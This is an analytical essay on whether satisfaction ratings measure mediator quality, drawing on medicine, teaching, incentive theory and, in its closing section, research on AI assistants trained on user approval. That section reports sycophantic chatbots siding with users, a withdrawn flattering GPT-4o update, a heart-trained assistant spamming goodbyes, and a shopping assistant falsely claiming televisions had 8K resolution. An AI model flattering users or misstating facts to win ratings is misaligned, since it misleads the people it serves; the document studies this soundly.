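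None of the 2026 research directly repeats these experiments on later deals. Townsend and colleagues come closest, because they asked whether people wanted to work with a partner again. In the MBA course, 94.4 percent said yes about women and 91.9 percent said yes about men. The researchers calculate that this small difference could add up. If a partnership continues with probability *q* after each deal, the expected number of deals is 1 / (1 − *q*), or about 17.9 for women and 12.3 for men. A gap of 2.5 percentage points would therefore produce 45 percent more deals. The calculation assumes that a partnership ends only when somebody refuses to continue, but most business relationships also end for other reasons.

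### When rapport is worth a worse deal

The same formula gives a rough idea of when a warm mediator's lower joint gains might be worth accepting. In the dispute over the faulty product, the even split was worth 100 points and the trade 140. Suppose each later deal between the buyer and seller is worth as much as the first, and that if they start with the trade, they have a 50 percent chance of doing business again after each deal. The trade then has an expected total of 140 / (1 − 0.5) = 280 points. To match it, the split would have to raise the chance of another deal to about 64 percent, because 100 / (1 − 0.64) is about 280.

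Raising the chance of a later deal from 50 to 64 percent might be possible for a supplier and a regular customer. If good feelings also improve the later deals, as they did in the two-round experiment, a smaller increase would be enough. Two strangers who will never meet again have no chance of a later deal either way, so the split loses 40 points that they can't recover. They may still have found the negotiation more pleasant, which is worth something.

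Even a supplier and a regular customer might not have to choose between a good deal and good feelings about it. *Parallel and Divergent Predictors of Objective and Subjective Value in Negotiation* distinguishes behavior and circumstances that improve both the deal and people's feelings from those that improve one and harm the other. The women in the MBA course made a better impression without getting worse deals.

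A survey about the mediator may also measure the wrong relationship. The evidence that good feelings last concerns negotiations with a future employer or a bargaining partner. Mediation forms mostly ask about the mediator, whom the parties may never see again. Separated parents could both rate the mediator highly while finding each other impossible to deal with, and those ratings would be a poor guide to how the next school holiday will go.

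The inventory's questions about trust in the other side and the future of the relationship would be more useful to those parents, while scoring the agreement would be more informative for a one-off dispute over money. Researchers evaluating AI face the same choice. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a trial of an AI intermediary, measured success mainly by participants' satisfaction with the final agreement.

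## What happens when satisfaction ratings are rewarded: a model, and evidence from medicine and teaching

A court or company can use satisfaction ratings to choose which mediators to keep, and it can also reward high ratings, which encourages mediators to change how they work. Ratings may be a decent way to choose among mediators who aren't trying to raise them, but a poor thing to reward. Hospitals and universities have used ratings for both purposes for years, and researchers there often have better measures of outcomes than mediation programs do.

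### Choosing the highest-rated mediator

A small model helps to show when choosing by ratings backfires. Its numbers are invented. Suppose a mediator's average rating is

*R* = 0.3*Q* + 0.9*L* + noise,

where *Q* is outcome quality and *L* is displayed listening, or how attentive the mediator seems to the parties. An attentive manner may or may not be sincere. Both *Q* and *L* follow a bell curve and count standard deviations above or below the average mediator, and the noise has a variance of 0.1. The parties do reward quality, but they reward signs of listening three times as much.

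If quality and listening are unrelated, the variance of the rating is 0.3² + 0.9² + 0.1 = 1, so the rating correlates 0.3 with quality and 0.9 with listening. The quality correlation is slightly higher than the .25 correlation between points and feelings about the terms among the students who negotiated over recycling equipment. The highest of 100 ratings will on average be about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 2.51 by each correlation gives the top-rated mediator's expected scores, which are about 0.75 standard deviations above average in quality and 2.26 in listening. A program that could observe quality directly would have gained 2.51 standard deviations in quality, but choosing by rating still gets a better mediator, on average, than choosing at random.

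Now let *ρ* be the correlation between quality and listening. It might be negative if mediators who spend the session reflecting feelings have less time to work on the terms. The covariance of the rating with quality becomes 0.3 + 0.9*ρ*, and the variance of the rating becomes 1 + 0.54*ρ*. The expected quality of the top-rated mediator is therefore

2.51 × (0.3 + 0.9*ρ*) / √(1 + 0.54*ρ*).

Only the numerator can change sign, and it reaches zero when *ρ* is minus one third. Below that point, the top-rated mediator is worse than average.

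| Correlation between quality and listening | Expected quality of the top-rated mediator | Expected listening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.34 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 2.26 |
| −1/3 | 0 | 2.22 |
| −0.5 | −0.44 | 2.20 |

The parties in this model still recognize quality to some extent. If two mediators seem equally attentive, the parties give the higher rating to the one who gets better agreements. The problem in the last row arises because the most attentive mediators tend to get worse agreements, and the parties give more weight to attentiveness than to quality.

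Collecting more data doesn't help. With a correlation of −0.5 and no noise, the top-rated mediator's quality would be 0.47 below average instead of 0.44. Choosing from more mediators also makes the result worse. The top-rated of 10 would be 0.27 below average, and the top-rated of 1,000 would be 0.57 below. A program therefore needs to know whether highly rated mediators also get good results.

### Satisfied patients and good hospitals

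The best-known warning comes from medicine. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) studied 51,946 American adults who had reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated their care from 0 to 10. These questions are very similar to those on mediation feedback forms.

The most satisfied quarter of patients cost 8.8 percent more to treat in the following year than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for their health, income, insurance and earlier use of care. They also spent 9.1 percent more on prescription drugs. Among the 36,428 patients whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied had a 26 percent higher risk of dying than the least satisfied over an average follow-up of 3.9 years.

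Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients often request tests and treatments of little benefit, that doctors often agree, and that some of this care does harm. The difference in risk rose to 44 percent when the researchers left out the patients in the worst health, which counts against the alternative explanation that seriously ill people rate their doctors highly because they depend on them more.

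A reanalysis of the same survey makes the harmful-care explanation less convincing. In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu and colleagues separated deaths that medical care might have prevented from those it could not. Satisfaction predicted the deaths that care could not have prevented but had no significant link with the others, which is odd if doctors' behavior was responsible. However, only 21 percent of the 1,287 deaths, about 270, were in the preventable group, according to UCLA slides on the reanalysis, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also found that more than half of the patients moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so one year's answers are a weak guide to the care people received later.

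Several of the original researchers studied the question again in 92,952 patients. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), satisfaction was not linked to mortality after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, income and insurance. When they also adjusted for how healthy patients said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57 percent higher odds of dying within the two-year survey period. This link appeared only among women, whereas unnecessary treatment would presumably harm men as well. Jerant and colleagues suspect that characteristics of the women who are most satisfied with their doctors explain the link.

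All of these studies compare patients with one another, but a court choosing mediators has to compare mediators. A cheerful patient and a gloomy one can give the same doctor very different ratings. Comparing hospitals avoids much of this problem because each hospital's score averages over many patients, but sicker people may choose better hospitals.

Doyle, Graves and Gruber (2019), in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, got around that problem. In an emergency, the ambulance company that answers the call is largely a matter of chance, and companies differ in which hospitals they prefer. They could therefore compare similar people from the same postal code who were taken to different hospitals. They had records of 546,700 emergency admissions under Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older Americans.

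Going to a hospital that scored 10 points higher on patient experience (the average score was 67) reduced the chance of readmission within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points, from an average of 15.0 percent. It reduced the chance of dying within a year by 2.8 points, from an average of 37.2 percent. When Doyle and colleagues included three other measures of hospital quality, the reduction in deaths shrank to 2.1 points and was of borderline statistical significance. Patients' ratings may therefore add something to the other measures, but much of what they capture is probably good management that those measures also reflect.

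Higher ratings don't necessarily mean higher costs, either. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* summarizes work by Tsai and colleagues, who found that Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at hospitals with higher satisfaction.

The ambulance study is better evidence about choosing between providers than the studies of individual patients are. It suggests that hospitals are above the turning point in the model, so choosing a hospital by its ratings would help. One reason may be that the hospital survey covers things that directly affect recovery, such as whether staff explained the medicines and planned for the patient's discharge. A mediation form might be more informative for the same reason if it included a question about whether the mediator had checked how each proposal would work in practice.

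### Professors whose students do worse later

The evidence from teaching is less encouraging. At the US Air Force Academy, the registrar randomly assigns students to professors in required courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students to estimate how much each introductory calculus professor improved students' results, both in that course and in the later mathematics, science and engineering courses that depend on it.

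The Academy's rules remove most other explanations for the differences. All professors teaching the course use the same syllabus and exam. They divide the marking by question, so one professor grades question 1 for every student and another grades question 2, and a lenient professor can't do much to raise the grades of their own class. Students must take the later courses even if they did badly in calculus, so the data on those courses still include weak students.

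Professors with better student evaluations tended to improve results more in the calculus course (rank correlation 0.36) but less in later courses (−0.31). The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in the evaluations. All six evaluation questions that Carrell and West report were negatively related to later results, although three of these relationships fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

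If a correlation of −0.31 held in the selection model, the correlation between quality and displayed listening would be about −0.6, well past the turning point. A university that chose the best rated of 100 such professors would get someone about 0.78 standard deviations below average in their effect on later courses. But the expected harm to each student would be small, about 4 percent of a standard deviation in later scores, because a difference of one standard deviation in a professor's effect changes those scores by only about 5 percent of a standard deviation.

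Students of senior professors did worse in calculus and better afterwards. Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and less experienced ones may have kept closely to the material it tested. A mediator could similarly get the parties to sign quickly, leaving them to find out later that the payment schedule doesn't work.

Other research suggests that student ratings are useless for this purpose rather than harmful. In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) pooled studies of courses with several sections, each taught by a different instructor, that compared each section's ratings with how much its students learned. They found no significant correlation and attributed the positive correlations in earlier reviews to small studies. In the model, a correlation of zero between ratings and quality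 is the turning point, where choosing the top-rated person is no better than choosing at random.

These results conflict with the correlation of 0.36 for learning in the calculus course. The Academy study benefits from random assignment, but it covers one subject at an unusual institution. Neither finding gives a university much reason to expect the most lasting learning from its most popular professors.

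### Dividing effort between listening and the agreement

Choosing by ratings takes mediators as they are, but rewarding ratings gives them a reason to change. Suppose a mediator has a fixed amount of effort and puts a share *t* of it into displayed listening and the rest into working on the agreement. The results are

Rating = 0.3√(1 − *t*) + 0.9√*t*

Quality = √(1 − *t*) + 0.3√*t*.

The square roots give each kind of effort diminishing returns. Displayed listening adds something to quality because people may reveal more to someone who seems interested.

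The rating is highest when √*t* is three times √(1 − *t*), because 0.9 is three times 0.3. Squaring both sides gives *t* = 9(1 − *t*), so *t* = 0.90. Quality is highest when √*t* is 0.3 times √(1 − *t*), which gives *t* = 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08.

| Share of effort on displayed listening | Rating | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (best for quality) | 0.55 | 1.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 (best for the rating) | 0.95 | 0.60 |

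A mediator who started with no displayed listening would at first improve both the rating and quality by adding some. Once displayed listening passes 8 percent, the rating keeps rising while quality falls, a simple case of Goodhart's law. Training a mediator to the highest possible rating leaves quality 42 percent below its best.

Rewarding ratings could lower quality in this way even if higher-rated mediators get better agreements. Suppose mediators differ in skill, and that skill multiplies both the rating and the quality of the agreement. If they all divide their effort similarly, the highest-rated mediators will get the best agreements, just as the best-rated hospitals had the best survival. But if the program then pays mediators for high ratings, they all have a reason to move effort from the agreement to the display.

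The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumed numbers, and also on effort being scarce. Software could work on a proposal while a party is still typing, so its computing time may not be the limit. But the parties have limited patience, and a mediator that uses their time for sympathy has less time to ask what they would trade.

### Why a bonus for one task can hurt another

The effort model simplifies an established idea in economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure some of them much better than others. Their leading example is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test.

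In the model, the employer sees imperfect signals of what the worker did and pays a wage that rises with those signals. The worker then chooses how much effort to put into each task, weighing the extra pay against the cost of the effort. With a single signal, the combined benefit to both sides is

*B* − *C* − ½*rα*²*σ*²,

where *B* is the value of the work, *C* is its cost to the worker, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *α* is how strongly pay depends on the signal, and *σ*² is the variance of the error in the signal. The last term is the cost of making someone's income depend partly on luck.

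When a worker divides attention among several tasks, paying more for one draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract can therefore be a fixed wage, even if the employer has a good measure of one task and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. The case for rewarding the measurable task weakens as the other tasks become harder to measure. A reliable satisfaction survey therefore isn't enough to justify paying mediators a bonus for satisfaction if nobody is measuring the quality of the agreements.

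A fixed wage works only if people do a reasonable job without a bonus, and many human mediators presumably do. For an AI mediator, the closest equivalent would be to leave ratings out of training and use them only to find sessions that went badly.

The employer could also reward both tasks. If a developer rewarded the average of the rating and an accurate measure of quality, a mediator in the effort model would put 46 percent of its effort into displayed listening. Quality would then be about 10 percent below its best instead of 42 percent. The measure has to be accurate because a mediator could raise its score on a poor one without improving quality.

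Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. This would be awkward in mediation, because whoever drafts the terms has to know what the person who listened to the parties learned. But a program could at least base the drafter's reward on the agreement rather than on how the conversation felt.

### When better teaching feels worse

The effort model assumes that some things a mediator could do to improve the outcome would lower the rating. An experiment in university physics shows that this can happen in teaching. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. Both groups had the same content and handouts. The students in active classes learned more but felt they had learned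 less.

The students' complaints help explain this. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, some students found the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Because a smooth lecture is easy to follow, listeners can think they have learned the material when they haven't.

This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the differences between professors at the Academy, because the researchers controlled how each class was taught. Mediation may have the same problem. Ranking demands, estimating the chance of losing in court and considering the other side's position are hard and unpleasant for a party, who is much more comfortable when the mediator repeats their feelings back to them. But in the Maryland courts, asking the parties for solutions improved both their immediate reactions and the durability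 of the agreement, so useful work doesn't always lower ratings.

Explaining the purpose of the work may reduce the discomfort. TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* recommends that teachers "sell" active learning by telling students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning. This is sensible advice for a good class, but a bad teacher whose students are struggling because the explanations are poor can tell them the same thing. Chocolate and easy courses can also raise student ratings.

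### Paying hospitals for patients' ratings

Medicare has paid hospitals partly on the basis of patient surveys, whereas the physics experiment and the studies of patients and ambulances didn't reward anyone for ratings. Medicare began publishing the survey results in 2008 and tied payments to them in 2011. By 2015 patient experience made up 25 percent of a score that affected 1.75 percent of Medicare's payments to a hospital.

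*Patient hospital experience improved modestly* (Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues, 2017) examined patients' ratings of 3,452 hospitals from 2008 to 2014. The share of patients who rated their hospital 9 or 10 out of 10 rose from 64.3 to 70.9 percent. Most of the improvement came before the payments began, when the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year, compared with 0.55 points a year afterwards.

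Progress might have slowed even more without the payments, so the researchers compared 3,033 hospitals in the program with 419 outside it. Progress slowed by a similar amount in both groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even the hospitals with the worst initial ratings, which had the most room to improve, showed no clear benefit from the payments.

The comparison is imperfect because most of the hospitals outside the program were critical access hospitals, which tend to differ in structure from ordinary acute care hospitals, and the rest were in Maryland, which had its own payment system. Only about 30 percent of patients answered the survey. But the results were similar when the researchers matched hospitals on characteristics such as size and location.

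Papanicolas and colleagues suggest that the rewards may have been too small. A quarter of 1.75 percent is about 0.44 percent, so for a hospital that received $100 million from Medicare, about $440,000 depended on patient experience. The program divided this among eight measures, so each was worth about $55,000. Improving nurses' response times throughout a large hospital could easily cost more than that.

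A separate evaluation looked for effects on care itself. Michigan Medicine's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Falls Short of Goals* reports that over four years, pneumonia deaths at participating hospitals fell relative to those at hospitals outside the program, but deaths and quality of care did not otherwise differ significantly.

These findings don't confirm the effort model's prediction that rewarding ratings reduces quality, but they don't refute it either, because the payments didn't raise the ratings. The ambulance study can't resolve this, because its patients entered hospital between 2008 and 2012, mostly before the payments could have had much influence. A much stronger incentive might have changed both the ratings and how well they predicted survival.

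Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order services of doubtful value, such as advanced imaging for new back pain. Those doctors may have worked in practices that ordered more scans anyway, so this doesn't prove that the incentive was responsible. Patients can stay satisfied when a doctor refuses a request but addresses their concerns carefully, though that conversation takes longer than ordering a scan.

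### Pain scores and opioids

The most serious accusation against the hospital payments was that they encouraged doctors to overprescribe opioids. One survey question, reproduced in *Virtual reality for management of pain in hospitalized patients*, was "how often was your pain well controlled?" Another was whether staff had done everything they could to help with pain. A doctor could reasonably conclude that a stronger prescription would improve both answers.

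In interviews for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, several hospital clinicians blamed the link between payment and patient ratings for inappropriate opioid use. One said that staff wanted to avoid a "not satisfied" answer about pain, so they tried to control pain whatever the dose. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict, because hospitals received pain scores within weeks, while an addiction might never appear in their figures.

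But the payments weren't the only source of pressure. According to *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced standards for pain management in 2001. Hospitals came to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign" alongside blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and temperature. Opioid prescribing had been rising since the 1990s, so the payments, which began in 2011, can't have started the problem, but they could have made it worse. The clinicians in the interviews also mentioned the idea of a fifth vital sign, and we can't tell from their accounts how much influence it had and how much the payments had.

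It isn't clear that prescribing more opioids raises satisfaction. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) compared patients who had keyhole hip surgery before their hospital adopted a policy of prescribing fewer opioids with patients who had it afterwards. Satisfaction scores didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but only 25 of the 113 patients had surgery under the new policy, so the study could have missed a real drop. In the study by Papanicolas and colleagues, the payments didn't make pain scores improve faster.

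The survey's pain questions have since changed. *Stewarding Recovery from the Opioid Crisis Through Health System Initiatives* describes the revision as an attempt to shift attention from controlling pain, which often means medication, to assessing it adequately. This removes an obvious reason to prescribe more, but it also makes the survey a less direct measure of pain relief. Staff could score well on the new questions by asking about pain often and sympathetically, even if nobody treated it well.

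If Bloom and colleagues are right, some doctors may have prescribed opioids to raise scores that the drugs didn't affect. People working for a bonus have to guess what will earn it, and they can guess wrong. Training an AI mediator directly on ratings requires much less guessing, because the training reinforces whatever behavior raised the scores, including behavior that no manager would have thought to forbid.

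## AI systems trained on users' approval

Companies already train their AI chat assistants on users' reactions. These assistants usually advise one person at a time, so they aren't mediators, but people often ask them about quarrels with others. Researchers have studied whether people give better ratings to an assistant that takes their side, and whether training on such ratings leads an assistant to take the user's side.

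### Higher ratings for taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. Leaving out replies that took no clear position, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do about 50 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum's readers. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these posts.

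The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined that they had written one of four posts that the forum had condemned, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat the user's conduct as either justified or unjustified. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better and change their behavior.

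People who got supportive replies were 28 percent less willing to repair the relationship in the imagined conflicts and 10 percent less willing in the real ones. Yet in both experiments they rated the quality of the replies 9 percent higher. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their chances of using it again 13 percent higher.

The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports a 49 percent gap between models and people. It adds an experiment in which the researchers told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply.

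| Effect of supportive replies | Imagined conflicts | Imagined conflicts, stated source varied | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

Participants rated a reply lower if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict just as much. A warmer, more casual tone had no detectable effect on that influence. Supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which a party to a mediation needs in order to see what the other side might accept.

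The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the comparison chatbot was critical, not neutral, and some of the gap may come from its criticism making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, nobody established who had been at fault, so some people who didn't want to apologize may have done nothing wrong.

In the experiments, people gave the supportive chatbot better ratings. This can't show that training on ratings makes a chatbot supportive, because Cheng and colleagues set the chatbot's attitude through instructions rather than training. Still, a company that tested both versions on its users and chose by ratings would have kept the supportive one.

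### Feeling understood

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) reports a set of studies that use a neutral comparison and follow people for longer. These studies also used GPT-4o. Language models tend to agree by default, so the researchers had to add a second step to remove any approving language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

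The main study randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot at all. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do some harm.

By the end of the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people. They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though the researchers erased its record of each conversation before the next.

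These effects are small, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. They also ran a separate experiment on conflicts, with 1,099 participants. After one conversation, people blamed the other person no more with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, and considered that person's perspective no less. This suggests that criticism accounts for part of the effect in the earlier experiments, although those measured a different outcome, willingness to apologize.

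In another of the studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels and in random order, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 percent. These people were more likely than those who chose the others to say that it "understood me best", but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

This complicates the use of questionnaires to evaluate mediators. The UMKC form asks parties whether the mediator "listened carefully and understood what I said", and the answer may depend partly on whether the mediator agreed with them. The researchers used the same model for all three chatbots, gave them identical instructions about tone and style, and varied only how they responded to people's views.

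### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

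OpenAI released the new model because users in a small trial liked it, although some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so it was poorly suited to revealing that users' approval was the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage.

It isn't clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't report results for an otherwise identical version trained without the signal, which would have shown the signal's effect.

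### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chat assistant can react to a reply with a heart, which they do about once in every thousand replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of an assistant, which differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

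With the highest weight, hearts rose by 28 percent, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies, while the assistant's helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. With a lower weight, hearts rose by 9.7 percent and helpfulness fell by 4 percent. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' preferences.

Training a model to earn hearts made it say goodbye more often, because users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent in the version trained with the most weight on hearts. That version sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason, repeating "bye" in reply after reply when the user's messages were unclear. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

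Asking fewer questions would be a serious fault in a mediator. A mediator who didn't ask the buyer and seller of the faulty product about their priorities would probably miss the trade, but both might be happy with a short, cheerful session that ended in an even split.

The result resembles the effort model, but the helpfulness score is itself a prediction of what annotators would prefer, so the experiment can't show whether users ended up worse off.

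### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Williams and colleagues (2024) and Wen and colleagues (2024) reported language models exploiting flawed rewards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, added a direct measure of what the user got. They trained small language models as shopping assistants and had a larger model play the customers. A customer might need an 8K television, but only the assistant could see which products had that resolution.

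The researchers scored each decision separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 scored 0.8.

When the researchers trained the assistant on ratings given immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the purchase score fell below zero, meaning that customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered the real benefit to users in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

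For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants on ratings that the simulated customers gave after learning more about what they had bought. They then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 real people, who chose from a fixed set of questions and rated the service from 1 to 5.

| Average | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
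| Rating after learning about the purchase | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A survey taken right after the conversation would have found almost no difference between the two assistants, with a tiny advantage for the one whose users made worse purchases. Immediate ratings had a detectable relationship with the purchase score only among people who used the other assistant. A survey question can therefore be informative about one assistant but useless for another that was trained on the answers to it.

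The training ratings came from simulated customers, so real customers might have been harder to fool. But the real people in the test did buy the wrong things, and more of them regretted it.

Later ratings would help less in mediation. A television buyer soon discovers the screen's resolution, and a party to a mediation may discover that the other side hasn't paid. But a buyer and seller who accepted an even split may never find out that trading concessions would have been better for both. Asking them for another rating after six months wouldn't help unless somebody showed them the alternative.

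### How a slight preference grows in training

Raters don't need to be very fond of flattery for training to increase it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show this mathematically. In an idealized version of training on a reward model, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(*βr*),

where *r* is the reward for the reply and *β* is how hard the training pushes toward high rewards.

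Suppose that a model agrees with mistaken users in 20 percent of its replies and corrects them in the rest. Suppose also that raters comparing one reply of each kind prefer the agreeing one 55 percent of the time. The standard way of turning comparisons into rewards then gives agreeing replies a reward that is higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The share of agreeing replies rises from 20 to 41 percent with *β* = 5, and to 65 percent with *β* = 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how training can turn a slight preference among raters into a large increase in agreement with mistaken users.

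The same process reduces sycophancy when replies that correct the user receive higher rewards. Shapira and colleagues tested several publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, replies that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than replies that corrected them. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies increased agreement on those questions and decreased it on the others.

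Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) have since analyzed three collections of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They found only a weak preference for agreement, much of it in cases where the user was right. In votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 28.4 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8 percent. In another collection, with raters from five countries, the figures were almost equal.

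This weakens the idea that people simply teach AI to flatter them. But the researchers didn't train a model on the comparisons, and in the calculation above even a weak preference grows. Chatbot Arena users also had a much stronger preference in the cases most like mediation. When they made unfounded moral or interpersonal claims, they favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. For such claims, the difference was 3.4 points in a second collection, where paid workers judged replies as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in the five-country one.

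Chatbot Arena users usually judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes sycophancy worse, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will prefer the reply that repeats it. They haven't tested the idea, and the three collections differ in too many other ways to settle it. If they are right, parties to a dispute would make poor raters, because each has a strong belief about who is to blame.

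### Measures against sycophancy

The most direct measure is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example, subtracting 0.20 from the reward for agreeing replies would keep their share at 20 percent. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. But the developer needs to know which beliefs are false, and perhaps nobody does in a dispute over what two people said to each other on the telephone.

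Developers can also replace users' ratings with those of an AI judge, but the judge's instructions can still reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 appealing values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small model with each set of instructions, and again with instructions favoring the opposite value.

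On average, the small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases after training on the appealing values and in 36.9 percent after training on their opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect. A developer who used an AI judge to reward supportive mediators could therefore end up with a somewhat sycophantic mediator, even without training it on parties' survey responses.

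After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests before releases and block a release over sycophancy even if users liked the model. It also proposed letting users choose between personalities, but this seems less promising because most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot.

Some models now do very well on tests of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, and the models' rates of such agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. The lowest rate shows that a model can be pleasant enough to sell with very little sycophancy.

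The models did worse when given a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. The profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A mediator normally knows a lot about both parties, so a test that leaves out the background of the dispute could make an AI mediator look better than it is.

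### Two raters with opposed interests

None of these experiments had two raters who wanted different things. A second rater should discourage an AI mediator from favoring one side, but does much less to discourage flattery, especially if the mediator talks to the parties separately.

The case for optimism is that favoritism can cancel out when both parties rate the assistant. Suppose each party's rating rises with the points that party gets, and the developer rewards the sum of the two ratings. In the dispute over the faulty product, an assistant that served only the buyer would earn the most by getting a full refund and a full apology, which gives the buyer 100 points and the seller none. When both ratings count, that agreement earns no more than the even split, which also totals 100 points, and the trade earns more because it totals 140. Adding a second rater therefore makes the assistant's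 reward depend on joint gains instead of outcome favorability.

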